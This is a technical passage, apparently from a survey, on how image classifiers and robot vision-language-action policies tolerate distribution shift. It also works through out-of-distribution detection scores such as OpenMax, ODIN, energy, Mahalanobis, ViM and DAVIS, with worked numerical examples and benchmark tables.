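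The axes of these plots use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 95% becomes 1.64.

A simple theoretical case shows how a line can arise. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds in a space of many dimensions, centred at *μ* and −*μ*, with spread *σ*. A linear classifier separates them along a direction *θ* of length 1, and its accuracy is Φ(*θ*·*μ* / *σ*). Now let a shift multiply the centre by *α* and the spread by *γ*, and move the centre a distance *κ* in a random direction *Δ*. The new accuracy satisfies

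Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (*α* / *γ*) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *κ* (*θ*·*Δ*) / (*γσ*)

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so *θ*·*Δ* is close to zero and the last term nearly vanishes. Every linear classifier then lies near one line with slope *α* / *γ*. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 95% falls to about 88%, and 90% falls to about 82%.

This case also suggests that the pattern should fail when a shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line explained only 44% of the variation when the noise was independent at every pixel, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

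Some natural shifts break the pattern too. In a WILDS dataset on breast cancer tissue, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the slope, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under the shift. An engineer can therefore rely on ordinary accuracy to choose between two models only if the line holds for the shift in question.

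### Effective robustness

Where the line does hold, it helps to separate tolerance from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model that drops from 80% to 75% under a shift with one that drops from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy on shifted data but has lost far more. They define *effective robustness* as the height above the line:

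*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model *f* on ordinary and shifted data, and *β* maps ordinary accuracy to the shifted accuracy the line predicts. If the line predicted 68% for the first model and 78% for the second, their effective robustness would be +7 and −2 points.

A training method can raise *ρ* while lowering a model's accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is how much the method changes accuracy on the shifted test.

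"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Tolerance of artificial corruptions did little to predict tolerance of natural shifts, and most methods designed to improve robustness gave no benefit on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of them, and the gains were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 percentage points more accurate on shifted images than its standard ImageNet accuracy predicted, while one trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points less accurate than predicted. These results come from 2020 networks, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

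### Random and adversarial perturbations

Everything so far concerns changes that happen without anyone intending to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich write a classifier's robustness to such changes as an average over corruptions *c*, weighted by how often they occur:

average over *c* of *P*(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*)

*Adversarial* robustness is a worst case instead. An attacker who knows the network looks for the most harmful change *δ* within a small budget *b*:

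minimum over ‖*δ*‖ < *b* of *P*(*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*)

A network can do well on average and fail in the worst case, because an attacker may find a pattern that random noise would almost never produce. Still, average-case and worst-case robustness are related. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers soon defeated, reduced one network's label switches under ordinary perturbations by 41%. However, in tests by Taori and colleagues, networks trained against attacks gained effective robustness to small changes between video frames but lost much of their accuracy. On one of the two video datasets, attack-trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on the shifted frames than ResNet-50 without that training.

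### Robot policies under changed conditions

Many current robot arms use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on simulated tabletop tasks, varying seven factors: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of objects. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 variants. Under its standard protocol, described in *DIVA* (2026), models train only on unperturbed demonstrations.

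The table gives success rates in per cent for five policies. The OpenVLA figures come from Fei and colleagues and the others from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a policy of the same name.

| Policy | Unperturbed | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, multi-task version (2025) | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 92.7 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
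| π0.5 (2025) | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| Cosmos Policy (2026) | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 82.2 |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 58.4 |

The last four policies score almost the same on unperturbed tasks but very differently on perturbed ones. No policy is best on every factor. *ΔWAM* reports the highest overall success rate, 87.8%, but its scores on the seven factors average about 83% when weighted by the number of variants in each, below π0.5's 85.7%. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, *ΔWAM* lists a success rate under camera changes of 13.8% as published and 61.0% in a rerun.

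Moving the camera usually reduces performance more than changing the lighting. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) attributes this to the mapping from perception to action. If the policy outputs movements in fixed world coordinates, an object at the same place in the image may require a different movement after the camera has moved. Unless the policy can infer the new viewpoint from the image, *p*(*y* | *x*) has changed, and the perturbation is no longer a pure covariate shift. In an extreme case, the success rate of the policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell by less than two points under changes in lighting, background or noise, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

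Fei and colleagues found that a second camera on the robot's wrist explained much of why lighting changes affected some policies so little. When they blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. Most policies with only the main camera performed far worse when the lighting changed. Tolerance can therefore come from a robot's hardware as well as its training.

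A small drop in performance when an input changes may also mean that the policy ignores that input. Rewording the instructions barely affected OpenVLA-OFT's performance, but on one group of tasks, deleting them barely affected it either. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object. Similarly, several policies coped with extra objects on the table but failed when the target itself had moved, which suggests that they had memorised its position.

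Results also vary between simulators. Lighting changes did not lower π0.5's success rate in LIBERO-Plus, but they cut it from 78.4% to 49.6% in RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, whose tasks require two arms. *ΔWAM* also reports small tests on physical robots. On an ingredient-moving task, π0.5 averaged a progress score of 0.73 under normal light, 0.53 under red light and 0.10 under green light. Each figure averages only three trials, so the exact values are imprecise, but they give no reason to assume that tolerance in a simulator carries over to physical robots.

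Most of these tests change one factor at a time. Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, and it succeeded less often than it would have if the two effects had been independent. A delivery robot at dusk in the rain with a bumped camera could therefore do worse than expected from tests of each condition alone.

### Augmenting the training data

*Data augmentation* alters training images while keeping their labels. Its main weakness is that a network may memorise the particular alterations. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur failed to help with other kinds. *AugMix* (2019) counters this with greater variety. For each training image, the method:

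1. applies several random chains of simple operations, such as a rotation followed by a shear;
2. blends the results with random weights, because one long chain can quickly degrade an image;
3. trains the network to label the image correctly and to give similar predictions for its different versions.

The loss for the third step includes the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of disagreement between predictions. For two predictions *p* and *q* with average *m*, it is

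JS = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

Suppose the robot's classifier gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and "bin" 0.1 for a clean image. The penalty is about 0.10 if it gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the altered version, but only about 0.01 if it gives 0.8 and 0.2. Training to reduce the penalty therefore pushes the predictions for the two images closer together.

Augmentation works best when the designer's alterations resemble the changes that occur in deployment. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary images and versions redrawn in various artistic styles reduced its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 69.3%, but most of the augmentation methods that Taori and colleagues tested did not help with natural shifts. A poorly chosen alteration can also introduce errors. Mirroring street scenes is harmless for finding pedestrians but would teach the robot to confuse left and right arrows.

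### Randomising the simulator

Real trials are slow and can damage a robot, so engineers often train a policy in simulation first. To prepare it for the differences between the simulator and the world, they draw a new setting *ξ* for each simulated run, which may include the position of a lamp, the texture of a table, the camera angle or the friction of a surface. They then look for the policy *π* with the lowest average loss:

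minimum over *π* of the average over *ξ* of loss(*π*, *ξ*)

Engineers hope that the real world will resemble one more draw from the same range.

Fei and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied simulated scenes. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With new starting poses, it improved only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Unlike a new viewpoint, which leaves the necessary movement the same, a new pose may require movements that the demonstrations did not contain.

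The 92.8% on camera changes measures tolerance of variation represented in the training scenes, not of unforeseen variation, because those scenes came from the same kind of automatic variation as the test scenes. The ImageNet-C rules discourage this practice. The tests were also run only in simulation, so they do not show how much of the gain would carry over to a physical robot.

Randomisation can also omit the factor that matters. In RoboTwin, the benchmark on which RoboTwin 2.0-Plus builds, ΔWAM succeeded in 92.8% of attempts in clean scenes and 92.1% in randomised ones. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a separately trained version succeeded in only 19.1% of attempts when the camera moved.

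### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall while failing a small group. Koh and colleagues describe a different aim for data with known domains *d*:

minimum over *f* of the maximum over *d* of loss_d(*f*)

where loss_d(*f*) is the average loss of model *f* on domain *d*. In practice, the training procedure can measure the loss for each domain at regular intervals and give more weight to examples from the worst one.

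The satellite figures illustrate the trade-off. If three quarters of the test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the model with 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa would average 49.7%. An alternative with 50% and 45% would average 48.8%. Ordinary training would select the first model and worst-group training the second.

The method requires a domain label for each training example, and a model can easily memorise a domain with few examples. The method can protect only the groups that the designers have identified. A delivery company that balances performance across its current neighbourhoods has no guarantee of performance in a neighbourhood it has never entered. The methods that Koh and colleagues tested did not close the gap between performance on ordinary and shifted data in the WILDS datasets.

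### Pretraining and fine-tuning

*Pretraining* is another source of tolerance. A network first learns from a large, varied dataset, and engineers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller dataset for the actual task. The larger dataset may include viewpoints, weather and lighting that the smaller one lacks.

Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. On small photographs and satellite images, the fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on the wildlife photographs they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet contains many camera angles, which would help with photographs from new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

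Fine-tuning can remove part of the benefit. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which pretrained models gained ordinary accuracy during fine-tuning but lost some effective robustness (their height above the line). A likely explanation is that the network comes to depend on patterns that work in the narrow task data and uses less of what it learned from the broad collection.

In robotics, the evidence that pretraining makes policies more tolerant is mixed. *StarVLA-α* (2026) suggests that its policy's tolerance on LIBERO-Plus comes from a strong pretrained vision-language model, since the policy had no special training for robustness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes the differences between its policies to how the signal from the pretrained model enters the policy. ΔWAM started from a pretrained video model but had no large-scale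 pretraining on robot data, and it still outperformed π0.5 on perturbations to starting poses and on noise. Pretraining therefore seems useful, but its scale alone does not determine how tolerant a policy is.

### The limit of tolerance

Networks tolerate the kinds of variation represented in their training, whether through altered images, random simulator settings, known groups or a broad pretraining dataset. None of these methods teaches a network to detect inputs outside that range. Training on outliers can, but it may reduce tolerance.

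The gap matters most under semantic shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks. The network may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares some of the features that separate the two vehicles. Making the network more tolerant of blur or darkness would not correct this error and could make it more stable.

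## Scoring unfamiliar inputs with a trained classifier

When a network labels a dog as a truck, the dog's features and logits may still differ from those of real trucks. The largest family of detectors uses such differences without changing the classifier's weights. Researchers call these detectors *post hoc* methods because engineers can add them after training.

### Open-space risk

Open-set recognition research offers one explanation for why an ordinary classifier accepts unfamiliar inputs. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) considers the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. If one class is "dog", the classifier gives that label to everything on one side of the boundary, including points far from any dog in the training data.

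They call the region far from all known examples *open space*. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier recognises *x* as the class of interest and 0 otherwise. The *open-space risk* is

*R*ₒ(*f*) = ∫ₒ *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ₛ *f*(*x*) d*x*

where *O* is the open space and *S* is a large ball that contains both the accepted open space and the training examples of the class. The risk is the share of the accepted region that lies far from those examples.

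Suppose *S* is a disc of radius 10 and the pedestrians in the training data fill a smaller disc of radius 1. A straight boundary through the centre of *S* assigns an area of 50π to "pedestrian", of which only π is near the examples, so the risk is 0.98. A classifier that accepts only points within 2 units of the centre of the smaller disc covers an area of 4π, so its risk is 0.75.

A classifier could keep this risk low by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise a sum, *R*ₒ(*f*) + *λR*ₑ(*f*), where *R*ₑ measures errors on the training data and *λ* weights those errors. Their method adds a second plane to the support vector machine and accepts only points between the two. This removes much of the open space, but the accepted region still extends without limit along the planes. The definition of the risk also doesn't specify how to measure distance, or whether to measure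 it between pixels or a network's internal numbers.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, measured distance between logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high logit for "hammerhead" and raised logits for other sharks and large fish. An image synthesised to fool the network into answering "hammerhead" often lacks those other raised logits.

Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax. Before deployment, it does the following for each class:

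1. average the logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly;
2. measure how far each of those images is from the average;
3. fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (20 in the main experiments).

The fitted distribution turns a new image's distance into a probability *W* that the image is an outlier for that class. OpenMax then lowers the *α* largest logits. For the class ranked *i*, the new logit is

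*z*ᵢ′ = *z*ᵢ (1 − *W*ᵢ (*α* − *i*) / *α*)

and the total amount removed becomes the logit of an extra class, "unknown". Softmax converts the new logits into probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" comes first or if the top probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − *W* in place of *W*, which would penalise typical images most and contradicts the paper's own description.)

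For the power line, the robot's classifier produced logits of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 each for "bicycle" and "bin". Suppose *α* is 3 and the outlier probabilities are 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "bicycle". Their logits fall to 1.6 and 0.8, and the total removed, 2.6, becomes the logit for "unknown". The logit for "bin" stays at 1 because its rank gives it a weight of zero. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.58, and that of "pedestrian" falls from 0.91 to 0.21.

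Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on the "unknown" probability limits open-space risk. But they measured this risk in the space of logits, and their proof does not guarantee that an unfamiliar image will land far from the known classes in that space. They acknowledge that an unknown species of shark may produce nearly the same pattern as a known one.

A test of OpenMax with AlexNet used 50,000 familiar images, 15,000 images from classes absent from training and 15,000 synthetic fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It was especially good at rejecting the fooling images, which made up half of the unfamiliar ones, so the total probably overstates its advantage on natural novelties. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) later removed OpenMax's class averages and distances, modelled the logits directly and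 reported better results.

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is the classifier's top probability:

*S*(*x*) = max *p*ᵢ

If an unfamiliar image matches no class well, a classifier may spread its probability over several classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this happens often enough to help detect unfamiliar images. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of unfamiliar scenes an average top probability of 72%, but that probability still separated them from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.95.

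The method did worse when unfamiliar inputs resembled familiar ones. With a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, it detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC was only 0.61 for words from weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. On the weblogs, the network gave its top label an average probability of 93%.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the method with showing that a detector can work without a model of *p*(*x*) by using the *p*(*y* | *x*) that any classifier provides.

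### ODIN

ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues introduced, widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images in two ways. It divides the logits by a *temperature* *T* before applying softmax:

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / (exp(*z*₁ / *T*) + … + exp(*z*ₖ / *T*))

At a temperature of 1, this is ordinary softmax, and the power line's top probability is 0.91. At 10 it is 0.40, and at 1,000 it is 0.334, barely above one third. Every image's score ends up close to 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, but a detector needs only the order of the scores. At a high temperature, exp(*z* / *T*) is close to 1 + *z* / *T*, so

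max *p*ᵢ(*T*) ≈ (1 / *K*) (1 + (*z*ₘₐₓ − *z̄*) / *T*)

where *z̄* is the average logit. The order then depends on how far the largest logit stands above the average of all the logits. At a temperature of 1, it depends mostly on the few closest competitors.

ODIN also changes the image slightly:

*x̃* = *x* − *ε* sign(−∇ₓ log *S*(*x*; *T*))

The gradient ∇ₓ shows how the score *S* responds to each pixel, and the formula moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raises the score. This tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The network then processes the altered image, and the detector uses the new score.

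ODIN reduced FPR95 from 82.2% to 44.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and tested with unfamiliar photographs from a resized ImageNet collection. However, Liang and colleagues chose *T* and *ε* using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection on which they then tested the detector. A delivery company has no such sample of the next strange object in the street. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seems not to matter much, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses *ε* without any OOD data.

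### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Consider two images whose logits differ by exactly 4 in every class:

| Logits | Sum of exponentials | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 407.15 | 0.991 | 6 | 6.01 |
| 2, −3, −4 | 7.46 | 0.991 | 2 | 2.01 |

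Softmax cannot separate these images at any temperature. The *maximum logit*, max *z*ᵢ, can, and so can the *energy score*, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define as

*S*(*x*) = −*E*(*x*) = *T* ln(exp(*z*₁ / *T*) + … + exp(*z*ₖ / *T*))

With *T* = 1, this is the natural logarithm of the sum in the denominator of softmax. The energy *E* itself is low for familiar inputs, so the detector uses its negative. The link to softmax is

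ln(max *p*ᵢ) = *z*ₘₐₓ − ln(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

For the first image this is 6 − 6.01, and for the second it is 2 − 2.01. Both terms tend to be high for familiar images, so the subtraction removes most of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Liu, Owens and colleagues show the effect on real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but the two images' energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

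The energy score reduced that network's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% across six collections of unfamiliar images. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC on images of textures fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The improvement was therefore concentrated near the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

The paper also offers a theoretical justification based on energy-based models, in which the probability density of an input is proportional to exp(−*E*(*x*)), so inputs with lower energy are more likely. But ordinary training does not make a classifier into such a model. If the network added 10 to every logit for one image, the image's energy score would rise by 10 while its training loss stayed the same. Training therefore does not directly control the score, and whether familiar images score higher has to be tested empirically.

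The energy score and the maximum logit are close when one class dominates, but the energy score can exceed the maximum logit by up to ln *K*, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one image a logit of 8 for a single class and 0 for the rest, and gives another image a logit of 2 for every class. Their energy scores are 8.3 and 8.9, so the second image is ranked as more familiar even though it fits no class in particular. Their maximum logits are 8 and 2, which rank the first image as more familiar.

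### Mahalanobis distance

A feature may be highly unusual and still hardly affect the logits if it does not help distinguish between classes, such as pedestrians and bicycles. Feature-based scores measure the features directly.

The Mahalanobis score, as Li and colleagues describe it, treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. For an image with features *h*,

*S*(*x*) = −min over *c* of (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c)

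where *μ*_c is the average feature vector of class *c* and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely features spread in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes a deviation count for more in a direction where familiar images vary little.

In an example with two features, pedestrians are centred at (0, 0) and bicycles at (8, 1). Both classes have a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second, so the inverse covariance matrix multiplies squared deviations by 0.25 along the first and 4 along the second.

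| Image | Ordinary distance to "pedestrian" | Mahalanobis value for "pedestrian" | Mahalanobis value for "bicycle" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (3, 0) | 3 | 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 | 25 × 0.25 + 1 × 4 = 10.25 | −2.25 |
| B, at (0, 2) | 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 64 × 0.25 + 1 × 4 = 20 | −16 |

B is closer to the pedestrians in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away in a direction where pedestrians hardly vary, while A is only one and a half away. With a threshold of −9, the detector would accept A and flag B.

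### Nearest neighbours

A class can form more than one cluster in feature space. Suppose bicycles seen from the side have features near (−3, 0) and bicycles seen from the front have features near (3, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so an unfamiliar object with features there would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero from the bicycle class, although the nearest bicycle image is about 3 units away.

The nearest-neighbour score avoids this by storing the features of individual training images:

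*S*(*x*) = −‖*h* − *h*₍ₖ₎‖

Here *h*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th closest stored feature vector. Using the *k*th neighbour rather than the first reduces the effect of a single odd training image. The score assumes nothing about the shape of a class, but it requires much more memory. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each. Storing them at four bytes per number takes about 10.6 gigabytes, while class averages and one covariance matrix for the same network take about 25 megabytes.

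### ViM and activation shaping

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe its principle. Before deployment, engineers find the main directions in which the features of the training images vary. For a new image, the method measures the length *r*(*x*) of whatever part of its features lies outside those directions, and adds it to the logits as an extra "virtual" class:

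*p*ᵥ = exp(*a* *r*(*x*)) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ) + exp(*a* *r*(*x*)))

The constant *a* brings the leftover length to the same scale as the logits. A high *p*ᵥ indicates an unfamiliar input. If the power line has a virtual logit of 5 and ordinary logits of 4, 1 and 1, *p*ᵥ is 0.71. If its features lay almost entirely within the familiar directions, so that the virtual logit was 1, *p*ᵥ would be 0.04. An image can therefore have a low *p*ᵥ because it strongly resembles a known class or because its features lie mostly within the familiar directions.

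Other methods change the features before computing a score, often the energy score. ReAct reduces any feature value above a fixed limit to that limit, while ASH removes some values according to their size and rescales others. Both are based on the idea that extreme or irrelevant activations can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. For example, a feature might normally stay below 2 but reach 10 for the power line. If its weight for "pedestrian" is 0.5, limiting it to 2 lowers the "pedestrian" logit by 4.

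### Requirements and cost

Every method needs some familiar data to set a threshold. The table lists what else each one uses.

| Method | Works from | Prepared or stored | Settings to choose | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy | Logits | Nothing | None (*T* = 1 for energy) | Almost none |
| OpenMax | Logits | Class averages and Weibull fits | Number of distances fitted, *α*, probability threshold | Distances to the averages of the top *α* classes |
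| ODIN | Logits and gradients | Nothing | *T* and *ε* | A backward pass and a second forward pass |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Class averages and a covariance matrix | None in the basic form | A distance to every class average |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Features of the training images | *k* | A search through the stored features |
| ViM | Features and logits | Main feature directions and the constant *a* | Number of directions | One projection |
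| ReAct, ASH | Features | A limit or a pruning rule | The limit, or the share to remove | Recalculating the last layer |

ODIN's extra passes through the network at least double the computation, which is a serious problem for a robot that processes many frames a second. A nearest-neighbour search can also be slow, but engineers can speed it up by storing only a sample of the training images. The other methods need little computation compared with running the classifier.

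### Results on newer networks

Most of the original tests used small images and the convolutional networks of the time. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these scores on two newer networks trained on ImageNet, the transformer Swin-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B. The table gives averages over five *far-OOD* collections, whose images plainly differ from the training data. Hassan and colleagues took the figures for maximum logit and ViM from another paper and produced the rest.

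| Score | Swin-B AUROC | Swin-B FPR95 (%) | ConvNeXt-B AUROC | ConvNeXt-B FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.818 | 61.3 | 0.743 | 78.1 |
| Maximum logit | 0.738 | 64.1 | 0.723 | 68.8 |
| ODIN | 0.464 | 85.6 | 0.590 | 77.6 |
| Energy | 0.625 | 78.5 | 0.873 | 50.3 |
| ViM | 0.856 | 59.7 | 0.878 | 52.4 |
| ReAct | 0.855 | 59.4 | 0.875 | 51.6 |
| ASH | 0.165 | 99.5 | 0.860 | 54.5 |

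The energy score clearly beat maximum softmax on ConvNeXt-B but clearly lost to it on Swin-B. Limiting large feature values with ReAct raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.85 on Swin-B but made almost no difference on ConvNeXt-B. This suggests that a few very large activations caused much of the score's poor performance on Swin-B.

ASH did far worse than chance on Swin-B, because it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than ImageNet images. Reversing its sign would have given an AUROC of about 0.83, but an engineer without unfamiliar test images would have had no reason to reverse it. Even the best scores in the table accept at least half of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold.

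### What pooling discards

Researchers have since paid more attention to the features themselves. In many image networks, each feature begins as a grid of values, one for each region of the image, and the network averages the grid into a single number. A grid with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a grid with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 both average 1, but their maxima are 1 and 4, and their standard deviations are 0 and 1.73.

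Averaging helps a classifier recognize an object wherever it is in the picture, but Hassan and colleagues argue that it removes evidence useful for detection. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between familiar photographs and unfamiliar textures was consistently larger in the maxima than in the averages. Their method, DAVIS, replaces each average *μ* with either the maximum or *μ* + *γσ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation and *γ* is a constant, and then applies an existing score to the new features.

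On Swin-B, adding the standard deviation reduced the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 69.1% to 37.2% and raised its AUROC from 0.870 to 0.916. Using the maximum instead reduced FPR95 only to 66.7% and slightly lowered AUROC, so the choice of statistic matters. The main results combine DAVIS with the method that works best with it on each network. An engineer would have to choose that method without knowing what the robot will meet, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

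### Choosing a layer

Earlier layers contain information that the next-to-last layer may have discarded. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different layer worked better. They passed the output of each intermediate layer in several pretrained networks through the network's own final classification step and used the top probability as the score. Most networks detected unfamiliar images best at or near the last layer. A single middle layer occasionally did better, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

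Averaging the scores of several layers helped some networks more than others. Versions of CLIP, a vision-language model, did best with three to six layers combined, while ordinary supervised transformers hardly improved. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that CLIP's layers represent an image in different ways but often assign it the same class, so each layer can add information without conflicting with the others. In supervised transformers, early layers gave nearly equal probabilities to every class and so added little information.

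To choose the layers without unfamiliar images, the method scores a set of familiar images with each combination of layers and selects the combination whose scores are most concentrated, meaning that their histogram has the lowest entropy. On one version of CLIP, this reduced average FPR95 over four collections from 42.3% to 30.7%. Most of the gain came from textures, where FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, while on a collection of scenes it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The selection rule is a heuristic, because a useless score that gave every image the same value would have the lowest possible entropy, although always including the last layer makes this less likely.

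### Normalising and filtering features

The Mahalanobis score worked well on small-image datasets but was unreliable on ImageNet in early tests. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite later work in which normalising the features removed much of the problem, so the weakness was at least partly in the form of the features rather than in measuring distance to a class. Normalisation divides a feature vector by its length so that only its direction matters. For example, both (3, 4) and (6, 8) become (0.6, 0.8). Without this step, if familiar images of one class have feature vectors of very different lengths, they form a stretched cloud that a single covariance matrix may describe poorly.

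Normalising a feature vector discards its length, which can itself be evidence that the input is familiar. Some newer detectors use this evidence. NCI, for example, combines the vector's length with how well the vector lines up with the weights of the predicted class.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead filter the features before applying an existing score, keeping only the part that lies along the main directions of variation in the training features. In their tests, using one set of directions for all classes improved many scores on convolutional networks, while fine-tuned transformers benefited more from directions specific to the predicted class. Their approach is almost the opposite of ViM, which treats the part outside the main directions as the signal. Removing that part can help scores that it would disturb, but also discards the evidence that ViM uses.

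### Matching the score to the training

How a classifier is trained affects how well detectors can use it to spot unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues, whose work Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise, tested 21 post hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training recipe. No detector was best for all 56 versions. On average, detection improved with classification accuracy up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blended images.

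Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used *neural collapse* to try to predict which score suits a trained network. Neural collapse is a pattern in which the features of each class gather tightly around their average and the weights of the last layer line up with those averages. Scores based on class averages or decision boundaries did better in networks with more collapse, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the feature data did better in networks with less.

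They then trained a simple model to recommend detectors from eight measurements of collapse, all taken on training data. They trained it on data from one type of convolutional network, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. On average, the gap between its recommendations and the best available detector was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere. The comparison favours the recommendations, however, because the model could recommend several detectors and was scored on the best of them, whereas an engineer would have to choose one. The test also covered only convolutional networks, so it does not establish that measurements from a convolutional network would identify a good detector for a transformer.

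## Detecting with outlier examples, generative models and language

A classifier that has only learned to tell pedestrians, bicycles and bins apart may lack the features that distinguish a power line from them, and no score can recover features the network never learned. Engineers can try to fill this gap from outside the classifier by training the network on examples of other things, building a model of what familiar inputs look like, or comparing an image with words.

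### Outlier exposure

The method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* adds a large collection of unrelated images, the outliers, to the training data. The network learns to label familiar images as usual and to give every class the same probability when the image is an outlier. With *K* classes, the loss is

loss = average over familiar (*x*, *y*) of −ln *p*_y(*x*) + *λ* × average over outliers *x*′ of −(1/*K*) (ln *p*₁(*x*′) + … + ln *p*ₖ(*x*′))

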